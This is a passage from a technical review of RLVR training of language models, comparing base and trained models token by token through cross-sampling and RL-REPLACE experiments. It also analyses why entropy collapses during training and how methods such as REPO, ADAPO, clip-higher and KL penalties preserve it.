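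These results conflict less than they seem to with DAPO's changes at confident positions. The model in this test was trained with GRPO, as was SimpleRL, whose changes also favoured high-entropy positions. A score of 0.95 also allows exceptions. Most positions in a response are nearly certain, so a position with an entropy of 0.1 nats could rank above most of the text and still be confident by any ordinary standard.

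The result also depends on what counts as a change. On a separate set of 1,324 problems, Zhang and colleagues marked the tokens whose log-probability had risen least or fallen most, and the best single predictor scored only 0.63. When they used KL divergence on the same data, entropy again scored 0.95. Lv and colleagues found that the Relative Surprisal Index selected more of the high-divergence positions than entropy did. However, they measured only the share of those positions that each rule selected, and a rule can also increase that share by selecting more positions overall.

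A test restricted to forking tokens would therefore find many of the changes from conservative training but miss some of DAPO's. It would also cover many positions that training did not change.

### What changes at these positions

A large divergence can mean that a different token has become the most likely one, or that the base model's top token has become much more likely. For example, if the probabilities of two tokens change from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.95 and 0.05, the JS divergence is 0.119 nats, but their order stays the same. At the high-divergence positions in *Sparse but Critical*, the trained model's first choice matched the base model's about 30% of the time. More than 80% of DAPO's first choices, and more than 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's top three.

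Training rarely promoted tokens that had a very low probability under the base model. Under DAPO, about 5% of the first choices at high-divergence positions had a base probability below 0.01, and under SimpleRL almost none did. The team concludes that RLVR mostly selects among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, but says the rare exceptions may still matter for reasoning, since the stronger models had more of them. In a response with 300 high-divergence positions, 5% would be 15 tokens, and any one of them could change how the solution proceeds.

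Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, reached a similar conclusion using the base model's text instead of the trained model's. They compared four pairs of base and trained models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The trained models used GRPO or PPO, an older policy-gradient algorithm. The two models' first choices differed at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. Where they differed, the trained model's choice ranked, on average, a little below second in the base model. It fell outside the base model's top five at no more than 0.12% of all positions. The base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high where the first choices differed as where they matched.

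Reordering a few plausible candidates is typical of GRPO and DAPO, but it isn't a defining feature of RLVR. *Rebellious Student* (2026) compares GRPO with RLRT, which reverses the teacher's signal in self-distillation. GRPO left most positions close to the base model, while RLRT produced far more high-divergence positions and moved tokens from the base model's low-probability tail to the top.

### Swapping tokens at high-divergence positions

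A map of divergences doesn't show whether the changes have anything to do with the higher accuracy. To test this, the Qwen Pilot Team had the base and trained models write responses together, a procedure it calls cross-sampling. One model is in charge by default, and the other takes over for single tokens. At each step, both models compute a next-token distribution for the text so far. If the JS divergence between the two distributions is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the next token comes from the second model, and otherwise it comes from the default model:

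$$X_t \sim \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{second}}(\cdot \mid X_{<t}) & \text{if } D_{JS}(\pi_{\text{default}}, \pi_{\text{second}}) > \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\text{default}}(\cdot \mid X_{<t}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Both models then continue from the same extended text. In the forward direction, the base model writes by default and the trained model supplies tokens at high-divergence positions. The reverse direction swaps their roles. The team also limited the number of substitutions and measured how accuracy changed as it allowed more.

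The table shows how many swapped tokens it took for the default model to roughly match the other model's accuracy. The counts exclude takeovers in which both models produced the same token.

| Test | Tokens inserted | Threshold | Tokens changed | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL into base | 0.03 | 3.86% (38) | 8.2 | over 25 |
| AIME 2024 | base into SimpleRL | 0.05 | 5.0% (29) | 25.5 | under 8.3 |
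| AIME 2024 | DAPO into base | 0.08 | 7.8% (280) | 8.2 | over 44 |
| AIME 2024 | base into DAPO | 0.06 | 10.1% (173) | 44.8 | under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL into base | 0.05 | 1.53% (13) | 5.3 | over 14 |
| AIME 2025 | base into SimpleRL | 0.05 | 4.73% (31) | 12.7 | under 4 |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO into base | 0.1 | 6.47% (230) | 5.0 | over 33 |
| AIME 2025 | base into DAPO | 0.08 | 9.89% (181) | 32.0 | under 4.5 |

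On AIME 2024, swapping about 38 tokens per response was enough to raise the base model to SimpleRL's accuracy. Matching DAPO's larger improvement took about 280. Inserting base tokens into the trained models' responses erased the gains at a similar rate. On AIME 2025, the mixture of the base model and SimpleRL scored over 14%, slightly higher than SimpleRL alone at 12.7%.

The second model took over at more positions than the number of tokens that changed. For SimpleRL on AIME 2024, it took over at 75 positions, or 7.58% of the response, and at about half of these the two models produced the same token. Some of the 38 changes are random variation, because two draws from the same distribution often differ. If the probability is split evenly between two tokens, two draws differ half the time.

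Some recovery is guaranteed by the design. With a threshold of zero, the trained model would choose the token wherever the distributions differed at all, and the mixture would behave exactly like the trained model. The team proves a more general version for KL divergence. If $N_0$ is the number of tokens left to the base model and the takeover rule uses a KL threshold $\varepsilon$, then the distributions over whole responses satisfy

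$$D_{KL}(P_{\text{mix}} \,\|\, P_{\text{trained}}) \le \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}[N_0]$$

With a threshold of 0.03 and 950 tokens left to the base model, the limit on total divergence is 28.5 nats, which is far too loose to guarantee similar answers. But most of those positions diverge by much less than the threshold. If they averaged 0.001 nats, the total would be just under 1 nat, and the mixture would stay close to the trained model. The experiment therefore mainly shows how few tokens the recovery took.

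That number depends on the threshold, which the team set separately for each pair and direction. For Mistral-Small-24B, the forward threshold was only 0.002. The 0.1 cutoff for high-divergence positions is a convenient convention, and smaller changes may also affect accuracy. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates* chooses positions by the signed log-probability difference instead of divergence.

Accuracy depended on where the tokens were swapped. When the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions, accuracy rose only slowly with the number of tokens. With targeted swaps, it rose steadily as the limit on swaps increased, and even the first few tokens helped. Because the swaps always start from the beginning of the response, these curves don't show whether an early token matters more than a later one.

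Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader. Swapping them could still change the rest of the solution, because the model continues from whichever token is there.

### Swapping only where the first choices differ

Zhang and colleagues used a simpler procedure, RL-REPLACE, which needs no threshold. At each step, it compares the base model's most likely next token with the trained model's. If they differ, the trained model's token goes into the response; otherwise, the base model samples the next token as usual, at a temperature of 0.6.

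The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version trained directly from it with GRPO, without SFT. Zhang and colleagues removed from the training data any problems that duplicated those in AIME 2022 or 2023, and chose the checkpoint using separate validation problems. They drew 16 responses to each of the 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025.

RL-REPLACE took about 4% of tokens from the trained model and raised accuracy from 10.00% to 18.44%. The trained model scored 19.32%, so it recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77.0% to 108.6%. On MATH-500, RL-REPLACE recovered 106.6% of the gain for the same pair of models, 88.6% for Qwen3-8B and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

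Every RL-REPLACE response on AIME began with "Alright", which is how the trained model usually starts. The base model's most likely first token was usually "To" (51.5%) or "Assistant" (42.8%). "Assistant" continues the layout of the prompt rather than starting a solution, so part of the benefit may come from getting the base model to treat the prompt as a problem to solve. Zhang and colleagues tested several other changes to the base model to separate the effect of the opening from that of later choices.

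| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| Base model starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| "Alright", then the base model's own top token at disagreements | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| Trained model | 19.32 | 40.00 |
| Base model with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |

The word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain. The later replacements added another 5.2 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). Some of this could come from taking the most likely token instead of sampling, but using the base model's own top token at the disagreements added only 1.5 points to the opening. The remaining 3.7 points, about 40% of the whole gain, depended on the trained model's specific tokens.

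Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-REPLACE responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Of the 9,099 replacements that changed the text, 74.7% were ordinary changes of wording, 11.8% concerned mathematical formatting, and only 2.1% were openings or pauses such as "Wait". Across all responses, replacements were most frequent near the start, where *Sparse but Critical* also reports a peak. The replacement rate was 6.0% in the first tenth of a response and between 3.1% and 3.8% in the second half.

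One AIME problem shows how a single word can matter. The problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation, and the solutions fall into two families with 51 and 67 members. One RL-REPLACE response reached a total of 118. The base model's top choice for the next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's was "Wait". The response then checked whether the families overlapped, with most of the words coming from the base model. It found that they share the pair (0, 0) and gave the correct answer of 117. The base model alone failed this problem in all 16 attempts.

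Inserting "Wait" more often doesn't reproduce the effect (last row of the table). The rule tested there inserted the word wherever the base model was about to start a new section after a formula, whether or not there was anything to check. Even when the trained model chooses where to put "Wait", the answer can still be wrong. In one geometry problem, it added the word to correctly question an assumption about the diagonals of a rhombus, but the response kept the assumption and gave the wrong answer.

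### Accuracy over many attempts

RL-REPLACE also keeps more of the base model's variety. Among 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, measured by the first 300 characters. The trained model produced 3.2 and RL-REPLACE 9.7. Variety helps when a model gets many attempts, which researchers measure with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled responses to a problem are correct, the estimate is

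$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Zhang and colleagues drew 512 responses per problem from the base and trained models and 256 with RL-REPLACE. These are new samples, so the results for 16 attempts differ slightly from those above.

| Model | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@64 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26 | 31.02 | 43.29 | 61.64 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.77 | 39.41 | 51.85 | 61.40 |
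| Qwen3-4B, RL-REPLACE | 18.98 | 41.69 | 54.73 | 67.50 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77 | 38.64 | 50.18 | 68.33 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.32 | 50.10 | 57.35 | 66.82 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-REPLACE | 27.16 | 51.69 | 58.31 | 72.50 |

With one attempt, the trained 4B model scored far above its base model, but with 256 attempts it no longer led. RL-REPLACE nearly matched the trained model with one attempt and beat it by 6.10 points with 256 (confidence interval 0.82 to 11.02). With 256 attempts it also scored 5.86 points above the base model, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. Mixing whole responses from the two models didn't have the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues used the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest, pass@256 was 61.45%.

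The comparison matches the number of attempts but not the compute, since RL-REPLACE has to run both models for every token. Still, it shows that the trained model's useful choices can be separated from much of its loss of variety, so a model can have the changes that raise accuracy without being as repetitive as this trained model.

### What the swaps show about cause

Swapping tokens is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a correlation between divergence and accuracy. In the forward direction, the base model's parameters stay the same and only some of the tokens it continues from change. If accuracy then rises to the trained model's level, those tokens are enough to produce the gain. But most of the roughly 250 replacements RL-REPLACE made per response may have had no effect on the answer.

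Each inserted token becomes part of the text that the base model continues, so replacing 4% of the tokens can also change the other 96%. RL-REPLACE responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. The base and trained models' complete responses can have very little in common, even though the models differ at few positions when they process the same text.

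The randomness of the base model's sampling matters for interpreting these experiments. When Akgül and colleagues had both models always use their most likely token, replacing every disagreement matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs. The match was guaranteed because replacing every token on which the models disagree reproduces the trained model's response word for word.

Two other tests are more informative. In the first, inserting a random alternative from the base model's top 20 tokens at the same positions did no better than the base model alone, so the choice of token matters as well as the position. The second inserted the trained model's top token wherever the base model's entropy was above 1.2, without checking whether the models disagreed. This matched the trained model's accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter GRPO pair, came close for the PPO pair and clearly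 improved on the base model for the other two pairs. Entropy can therefore locate many of the important positions, but the trained model must still supply the tokens.

Reverse swaps are weaker evidence because spoiling a solution is easier than improving one. Accuracy could drop because the trained model's choices were essential, or because interrupting a response dozens of times with another model's tokens is harmful in itself. Inserting the same number of equally likely tokens from a third model would help separate these explanations.

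Even a successful forward swap doesn't show what kind of training produced the better tokens. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-0.6B-Base write responses, but took single tokens from Qwen3-8B, a much larger reasoning model, where the two disagreed most. With about 4% of tokens from the larger model, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.0% to 29.1%. With about 13%, it reached 52.4%, above the 43.4% of the small model's reasoning version. Taking 25% of tokens from the larger model at random positions gave only 26.4%, and taking an equivalent share at the start of each response gave 25.7%.

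The larger model isn't a trained version of the small one, so the two differ in size as well as in training. Yet the disagreements were again concentrated at a few positions, mostly early in the response and where the base model was uncertain. The overlap with uncertainty is partly automatic, because Shen and colleagues measured disagreement with cross-entropy, which is the sum of the base model's entropy and a KL divergence:

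$$-\sum_j p_j \log q_j = H(p) + D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

A position with high base entropy therefore scores high even if the two models agree perfectly. But the recovery in accuracy doesn't depend on this overlap, and it shows that a few well-chosen tokens from any sufficiently strong model may be enough to restore a weaker model's accuracy.

Nearly all of these experiments used mathematics problems, and most used Qwen models. The exceptions broadly agree. *Sparse but Critical* found similar sparsity with Mistral-Small-24B, and with the DAPO model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested their Llama pair only on MATH-500. Shen and colleagues recovered about 91% of the gap in pass@8 between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a stronger reasoning model based on Llama, but needed about 20% of tokens to do so. *What Broke & Why* predicts a similar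 pattern for agents that use tools over many turns, but leaves measuring it to future work.

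## How training keeps average entropy at the base model's level

Policy-gradient training usually lowers average entropy, so keeping it at the base model's level requires a method that counteracts the drop. Some methods spread out probability at every position, while others act mostly at forking tokens or favour rare tokens that earned a reward. A position-by-position comparison with the base model could therefore give different results for two models with the same average entropy.

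### Why entropy falls

Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derived how much one small policy-gradient update changes the entropy at a position:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{j,k}\left[A_j\,L_k\,(u_j \cdot u_k)\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $j$ and $k$ are two tokens drawn independently from the model's distribution. $A_j$ is the advantage of continuing with token $j$, and $L_k = \log p_k + H$ is the log-probability of token $k$ minus the average log-probability at the position. The vector $u_j$ is the gradient of token $j$'s log-probability, so the dot product $u_j \cdot u_k$ measures how much an update to one token's log-probability also changes the other's.

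If each position had its own scores, independent of all other positions, the formula would simplify to

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha \sum_j p_j^2\,(A_j - \bar{A})\,L_j$$

where $\bar{A}$ is the average advantage at the position. Entropy falls when the likelier tokens also have the higher advantages, and rises when the less likely ones do.

Suppose two tokens at a position have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the entropy is 0.500 nats. A response gets a reward of 1 if it continues with the likely token and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8. With a step size of 1, the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.071 nats, and an exact calculation shows it falling from 0.500 to 0.429. If only the unlikely token is rewarded, the formula predicts a rise of the same size, and the exact new entropy is 0.569.

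Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* that rewarding a likely token or penalising an unlikely one lowers entropy, while penalising a likely token or rewarding an unlikely one raises it. When they changed the clipping separately for each of these four cases, entropy moved as predicted. The boundary between likely and unlikely is roughly where $-\log p$ equals the entropy of the position, which is also where the Relative Surprisal Index described earlier is zero.

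In practice, entropy usually falls because a good base model already gives most of its probability to tokens that lead to correct answers. Jin and colleagues confirmed that rewards cause most of the decline. Training only on tokens with advantages of zero or more produced the most severe entropy collapse of all the methods they compared, while training only on tokens with advantages of zero or less kept entropy high.

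Entropy falls faster when training reuses the same responses. GRPO typically makes several updates on each batch of responses, while REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), as Petrenko and colleagues ran it, makes only one. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, and RLOO lost considerably less. The ranking reversed with Qwen2.5-32B as the starting model, where RLOO's entropy collapsed quickly and GRPO's did not, so the starting model matters as well as the algorithm.

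Clipping can slow the fall or, with suitable limits, prevent it. Petrenko and colleagues proved that if every token's probability ratio stays within the clipping limits, one round of updates can change the entropy at a position only within these bounds:

$$(1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}})\,H_{\text{old}} \le H_{\text{new}} \le (1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,H_{\text{old}}$$

With a lower limit of 0.2, these bounds still allow entropy to fall to 11% of its starting value in ten rounds. Clipping is also looser than the condition, because updates at other positions can push a clipped token's ratio further. Clipping with equal upper and lower limits mostly slows the decline in entropy, while DAPO's higher upper limit favours increases and can stop or reverse the decline.

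Random variation in sampling also lowers entropy, even if no token is better than any other. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that repeatedly trains on its own responses, each with a reward of 1. On average, the updates don't favour any response, but each batch contains more of some than others by chance. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and this noise moves them to either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.7 and 0.3, with equal chance. The entropy becomes either 0.325 or 0.611 nats, and the average of 0.468 is below the original 0.500. The loss accumulates because the next batch comes from the changed model.

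Their proof assumes that entropy is a concave function of the model's parameters along each update, which isn't guaranteed in a real network. But they also observed the decline in experiments, including one that gave every response a reward of −1. The four combinations above would alone suggest the opposite result, since most of the penalised tokens are likely ones, and penalising those should raise entropy.

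### Two controllers that aim for the starting entropy

Petrenko and colleagues developed two methods that measure average entropy in the first round of training and try to keep it there. Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO) changes the advantage of each token according to its log-probability:

$$A_{\text{REPO}} = A - \beta L$$

A positive $\beta$ raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones. To first order, this adjustment adds $\alpha\beta\,\|\nabla H\|^2$ to the change in entropy at the position. Since $\|\nabla H\|^2$ can't be negative, a positive $\beta$ pushes entropy up and a negative one pushes it down.

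REPO has two versions. REPO-D sets $\beta$ at each position in proportion to the entropy that the ordinary update would remove. It is mathematically equivalent to adding an entropy bonus to the training objective, but it needs only the log-probability of the sampled token and therefore uses less memory. REPO-R, the version in the main experiments, makes $\beta$ proportional to the size of the advantage and replaces $L$ with the plain log-probability. The advantage becomes

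$$A_{\text{REPO-R}} = \begin{cases} A\,(1-\zeta \log p) & \text{if } A > 0 \\ A\,(1+\zeta \log p) & \text{if } A < 0 \end{cases}$$

where $\zeta$ sets the strength of the control. At the maximum $\zeta$ of 0.05, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.01 gets 23% more advantage, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.5% more. If the response was worse than average, the rare token's penalty shrinks by 23%. REPO-R therefore restores entropy mainly by promoting rare tokens in good responses, and partly by protecting rare tokens in bad ones.

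$\zeta$ starts at 0.001, and a rule adjusts it after each round. If average entropy is below its starting value, $\zeta$ doubles, so it can reach its maximum in six rounds. If entropy is above its starting value, $\zeta$ halves. Once $\zeta$ becomes very small, it changes sign and begins to push entropy down.

The other method, Adaptive DAPO (ADAPO), adjusts the upper clipping limit instead of the advantages. The lower limit stays at 0.2. The upper limit starts at DAPO's usual 0.28, then rises by 5% each round that entropy is too low and falls by 5% each round that it is too high, within a range of 0.2 to 0.32. With the upper limit at 0.32, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.0132 in one round, compared with 0.0128 in ordinary DAPO.

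ADAPO's control is weaker when entropy is too high. At an upper limit of 0.2, clipping no longer favours increases in token probability over decreases, but it doesn't actively lower entropy either. If entropy keeps rising for other reasons, ADAPO can't stop it, whereas REPO can reverse the sign of its adjustment to push entropy down.

### How closely entropy matched

Petrenko and colleagues tested the methods on two Qwen3 models, using AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to complete tasks across simulated apps, and AIME, with responses limited to 4,096 tokens. They ran REPO-R on top of GRPO. The table shows the change in average entropy from the start of training to the best-scoring checkpoint. Each figure summarises three runs.

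| Model and task | GRPO | GRPO with adaptive entropy bonus | DAPO | ADAPO | REPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | −64% | −6% | +40% | −2% | −9% |
| Qwen3-32B, AppWorld | −57% | +27% | +298% | +102% | +7% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | −47% | not tested | +158% | +93% | +91% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | +40% | not tested | +519% | +198% | +117% |

Both controllers kept entropy steadier than DAPO, but only three of their eight results came within 10% of the starting value. A model described as "entropy-preserving" can therefore have twice the average entropy it started with. The AIME results may partly reflect timing, because accuracy peaked very early in those runs. The starting entropy was also low, so REPO-R's 91% increase for the 8B model was only 0.13 nats.

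Before training, the Qwen3 models solved fewer than 10% of AppWorld's standard test tasks. Reinforcement learning with ADAPO raised the 8B model's score to 53% while changing its average entropy by only 2%. This is the closest match to a base model's entropy, and the most relevant case for detection, because the average alone would barely reveal the training.

Other algorithms sometimes kept average entropy close to its starting level without any controller. In the same setting, entropy rose by 4% with RLOO, and the success rate reached 53%. With Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens, entropy ended 2% above its starting level and the success rate was 56%. Unchanged average entropy is therefore not evidence that a developer tried to preserve it.

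Preserving entropy can also help a model keep learning when it is later trained on a different task. When Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AIME and then AppWorld, or in the reverse order, the models first trained with GRPO did poorly in the second stage. Those trained with DAPO or REPO-R still produced varied responses and continued to improve.

### How rounding affects entropy

How training software stores numbers can also raise or lower entropy. Common training software rounds both log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, before computing the probability ratio for clipping.

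Petrenko and colleagues proved that this rounding makes the ratio slightly too high on average. Errors in the two log-probabilities are equally likely in either direction, but exponentiating their difference enlarges the upward errors more than the downward ones. Rewarded tokens therefore reach the upper limit too early, and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. This is the reverse of clip-higher, and it pushes entropy down.

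The average error seems too small to explain a large effect by itself. For a token with a probability of 0.05, the paper's formula gives an average error of about 0.002%. The error in a single ratio can be much larger, up to about 1.6% for the same token, which could matter when the ratio is close to a limit. In the paper's measurements, rounding changed the outcome of clipping for fewer than 0.1% of tokens.

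Even so, fixing the numerical problems made entropy rise instead of fall in one experiment. When Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on AppWorld using DAPO with standard rounding, its entropy collapsed. When they kept the model's outputs at full precision and switched training from bfloat16 to float16, a more precise 16-bit format, entropy rose rapidly. The switch to float16 also reduced the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, so rounding in the clipping ratio may account for only part of the change. The proposed mechanism is supported by results from RLOO, which doesn't rely on clipping and showed no measurable difference when outputs were rounded.

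A separate rounding problem affects tokens with a probability above about 0.9999999, where the factor $1-p$ in the gradient rounds to exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. This happened for 30 to 40% of tokens, many of them chat formatting or programming syntax. Correcting it had little effect because the true gradients there are tiny, which agrees with the earlier finding that most positions get almost no update of their own.

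### Entropy bonuses and confident positions

The traditional way to preserve entropy is to add a bonus of $\beta H$ to the training objective at every position. Wang and colleagues argue that this suits language models poorly because most tokens in a response should be nearly certain. Making a model less sure how to finish a word or close a bracket doesn't help it explore different solutions.

The gradients show why confident positions are vulnerable. With two possible tokens, the bonus changes the score of token 1 in proportion to

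$$-\beta\,p_1 p_2 \log\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

The push from the reward, derived earlier, is $p_1p_2(A_1-A_2)$, so the strength of the bonus relative to the reward depends on $\log(p_1/p_2)$. This is zero at an even split, 1.4 at 80-to-20 and 4.6 at 99-to-1. The bonus therefore has no effect at an even split and is strongest relative to the reward where the model is most confident. At confident positions, it raises entropy unless the reward or the effect of updates elsewhere outweighs it.

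*Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the entropy of individual tokens before and after training with too strong an entropy bonus. The original model had low entropy at most tokens and high entropy at a few, such as "To" and "Then". After training, nearly every token had high entropy, and the responses were mostly meaningless. One likely reason is that an unusual token early in a response raises the entropy of the tokens after it.

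A weaker or adaptive bonus can avoid this outcome. Petrenko and colleagues' adaptive bonus kept Qwen3-8B within 6% of its starting entropy on AppWorld, and the model's success rate was slightly higher than with plain GRPO. But they reported only average entropy, so the result doesn't show how much of the restored entropy went to confident positions.

### Clip-higher and forking tokens

Clip-higher raises entropy by letting rewarded tokens gain more probability per round. Wang and colleagues observed that the tokens a higher limit affects, those with high probability ratios, tend to be at high-entropy positions. They conclude that clip-higher restores entropy mostly at forking tokens and barely changes the rest. The entropy changes in their own DAPO run, described earlier, are consistent with this.

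This applies only to entropy. *Sparse but Critical* found that DAPO makes changes at positions where the model is confident. Such a change can give a position a new most likely token while leaving its entropy about the same.

Chen and colleagues point out that a higher limit also helps tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.7 can rise to 0.896 in one round instead of 0.84, which lowers the position's entropy. They therefore make the upper limit looser for unlikely tokens and tighter for likely ones. In their experiments, this steadily increased entropy, and the increase must have come mainly from rare tokens that earned a reward. A similar adjustment to the lower limit steadily decreased entropy because it let training suppress unlikely tokens further.

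With both adjustments, a developer can make entropy follow almost any schedule, but not all schedules return it to its starting value. One such schedule makes entropy swing between a gradually falling ceiling and a floor at 20% of the initial level, so the final model has much lower entropy than the base model.

Wang and colleagues found that training only on forking tokens, the 20% of positions with the highest entropy, kept average entropy higher from early in training until performance levelled off than training on the top 10%, the top 50% or all tokens. Training on the bottom 80% reduced it sharply. However, Jin and colleagues found that Entropy-Adv, which gives high-entropy tokens extra weight, made entropy collapse worse. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that strengthening learning at high-entropy tokens can magnify the change in entropy it is meant to control.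 It also cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature during training only delays the collapse.

### Penalties for leaving the base model

Unlike the methods above, a KL penalty compares the trained model's whole distribution with the base model's. It pushes the trained model towards certainty about the same token where the base model was certain, and towards the same split between the same tokens where the base model was undecided. The penalty therefore tends to restore entropy at the positions where the base model had it.

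A KL penalty is also the method most likely to hide localised changes, because it reduces the changes themselves. This can limit learning too. Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on competition mathematics problems and found that a strong KL penalty severely limited the increase in reward.

Selective penalties are meant to reduce this drawback. SENT, a method from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), applies a KL penalty only to low-entropy tokens. The penalty is strongest for those with a high covariance between advantage and log-probability, since they contribute most to entropy collapse. This preserves entropy at moderately confident positions that would otherwise become nearly certain, while the reward can still change high-entropy forking tokens without a penalty.

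Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, also restrain updates at high-covariance tokens, and both reduced entropy collapse in Jin and colleagues' comparison. *SCOPE* (2026) limits its control to about 5% of tokens. All of these methods directly affect mainly the tokens they select, but they can also change other positions through shared parameters. A penalty that keeps confident positions close to the base model and leaves forking tokens unconstrained could even make the remaining changes more concentrated at the forking tokens.

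### Matching a target distribution

Another group of methods tries to preserve variety among good responses instead of uncertainty at individual tokens. Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO), from Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, gives each response $i$ in a group a target share based on its reward:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{r_k/\tau}}$$

If two of eight responses are correct and $\tau$ is 1, each correct response gets a target of 0.238 and each wrong one 0.087. DMPO compares these targets with the relative probabilities the model gives the eight responses, calculated from each response's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared difference to GRPO's loss. Two equally good solutions have the same target, so the added term encourages the model to keep both.

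DMPO improved solution quality on a set of optimisation problems from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9%. These problems have many valid solutions of different quality, so a model that settles on the first one it finds will often miss a better one. DMPO doesn't aim for the base model's average entropy, and its target doesn't specify entropy at individual positions. Any entropy it preserves should appear wherever the good solutions diverge, which could be at a few forking tokens or at many small differences in wording.

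Huang, Yan and colleagues use a related method, conditional KL regularisation, which applies only to correct responses. They calculate how much more likely each one has become since the start of training, and penalise only deviations from the average gain. If every correct response becomes twice as likely, there is no penalty. If one becomes ten times as likely while the others stay the same, training makes it less likely and the others more likely. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength, this method reached higher accuracy with a similar variety of correct solutions.

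### Control of an average, not of each position

REPO-R and ADAPO average entropy over thousands of responses each round and compare the result with the first round's average. If entropy has fallen at some positions, an increase anywhere else can offset it. Neither method checks whether a position has returned to its original distribution, or even to its original entropy.

Each average is also computed over the responses the model writes at that point in training, so the starting and later values come from different text. If training leads the model to write longer explanations with more high-entropy connecting words, average entropy can stay the same even though the model has become more certain at each position of its old responses.

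REPO-D comes closer to controlling individual positions, because it aims to cancel the predicted loss of entropy at each one. But two tokens can swap probabilities without changing the entropy, so a method that preserved entropy at every position could still allow the model's preferred token to change. Of the methods described here, only KL penalties compare the distributions, and the conditional version does so only for whole correct responses.

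Keeping the average constant while accuracy improves may even require changes that ordinary training wouldn't make. For a single problem, Huang, Yan and colleagues split the entropy of the model's whole responses into three parts:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho\,H_{\text{correct}} + (1-\rho)\,H_{\text{incorrect}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of correct responses, $H_{\text{correct}}$ and $H_{\text{incorrect}}$ measure the variety within each group, and $h(\rho)$, which is at most 0.693 nats, is the uncertainty about whether a response is correct. In the experiments, incorrect responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Total entropy therefore falls as accuracy rises, even if correct responses remain as varied as before.

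For example, suppose the correct responses have an entropy of 100 nats and the incorrect ones 300. If accuracy rises from 20% to 60% and nothing else changes, total entropy falls from about 260 to 181 nats. To bring it back to 260, a controller would have to increase the entropy within both groups by about 44%. The formula describes whole responses, and the average per token also depends on their length, but the same effect can occur per token. A model that has learned to answer more problems correctly but has the same average entropy as the base model may be more uncertain than the base model at some positions.

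## What equal average entropy rules out and what it allows

Equal average entropy rules out only a few kinds of change, and two models that have it can still prefer different tokens at many positions. If one model is more accurate than the other, their responses must diverge by some minimum amount, whatever their entropy, but that divergence doesn't have to be concentrated at a few tokens.

### Changes that leave entropy the same

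Swapping two tokens' probabilities leaves entropy unchanged, but the divergence depends on how unequal the probabilities were. Suppose the base model gives "so" a probability of 0.80, "wait" 0.15 and "but" 0.05, and training swaps the first two. Entropy stays at 0.613 nats, but the model now writes "wait" 80% of the time instead of 15%. The JS divergence is 0.244 nats, more than twice the usual threshold for a high-divergence position, and the KL divergence is 1.09 nats.

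If two tokens with probabilities $p$ and $q$ trade places, the divergences are

$$D_{KL} = (p-q)\log\frac{p}{q}, \qquad D_{JS} = p\log\frac{2p}{p+q} + q\log\frac{2q}{p+q}$$

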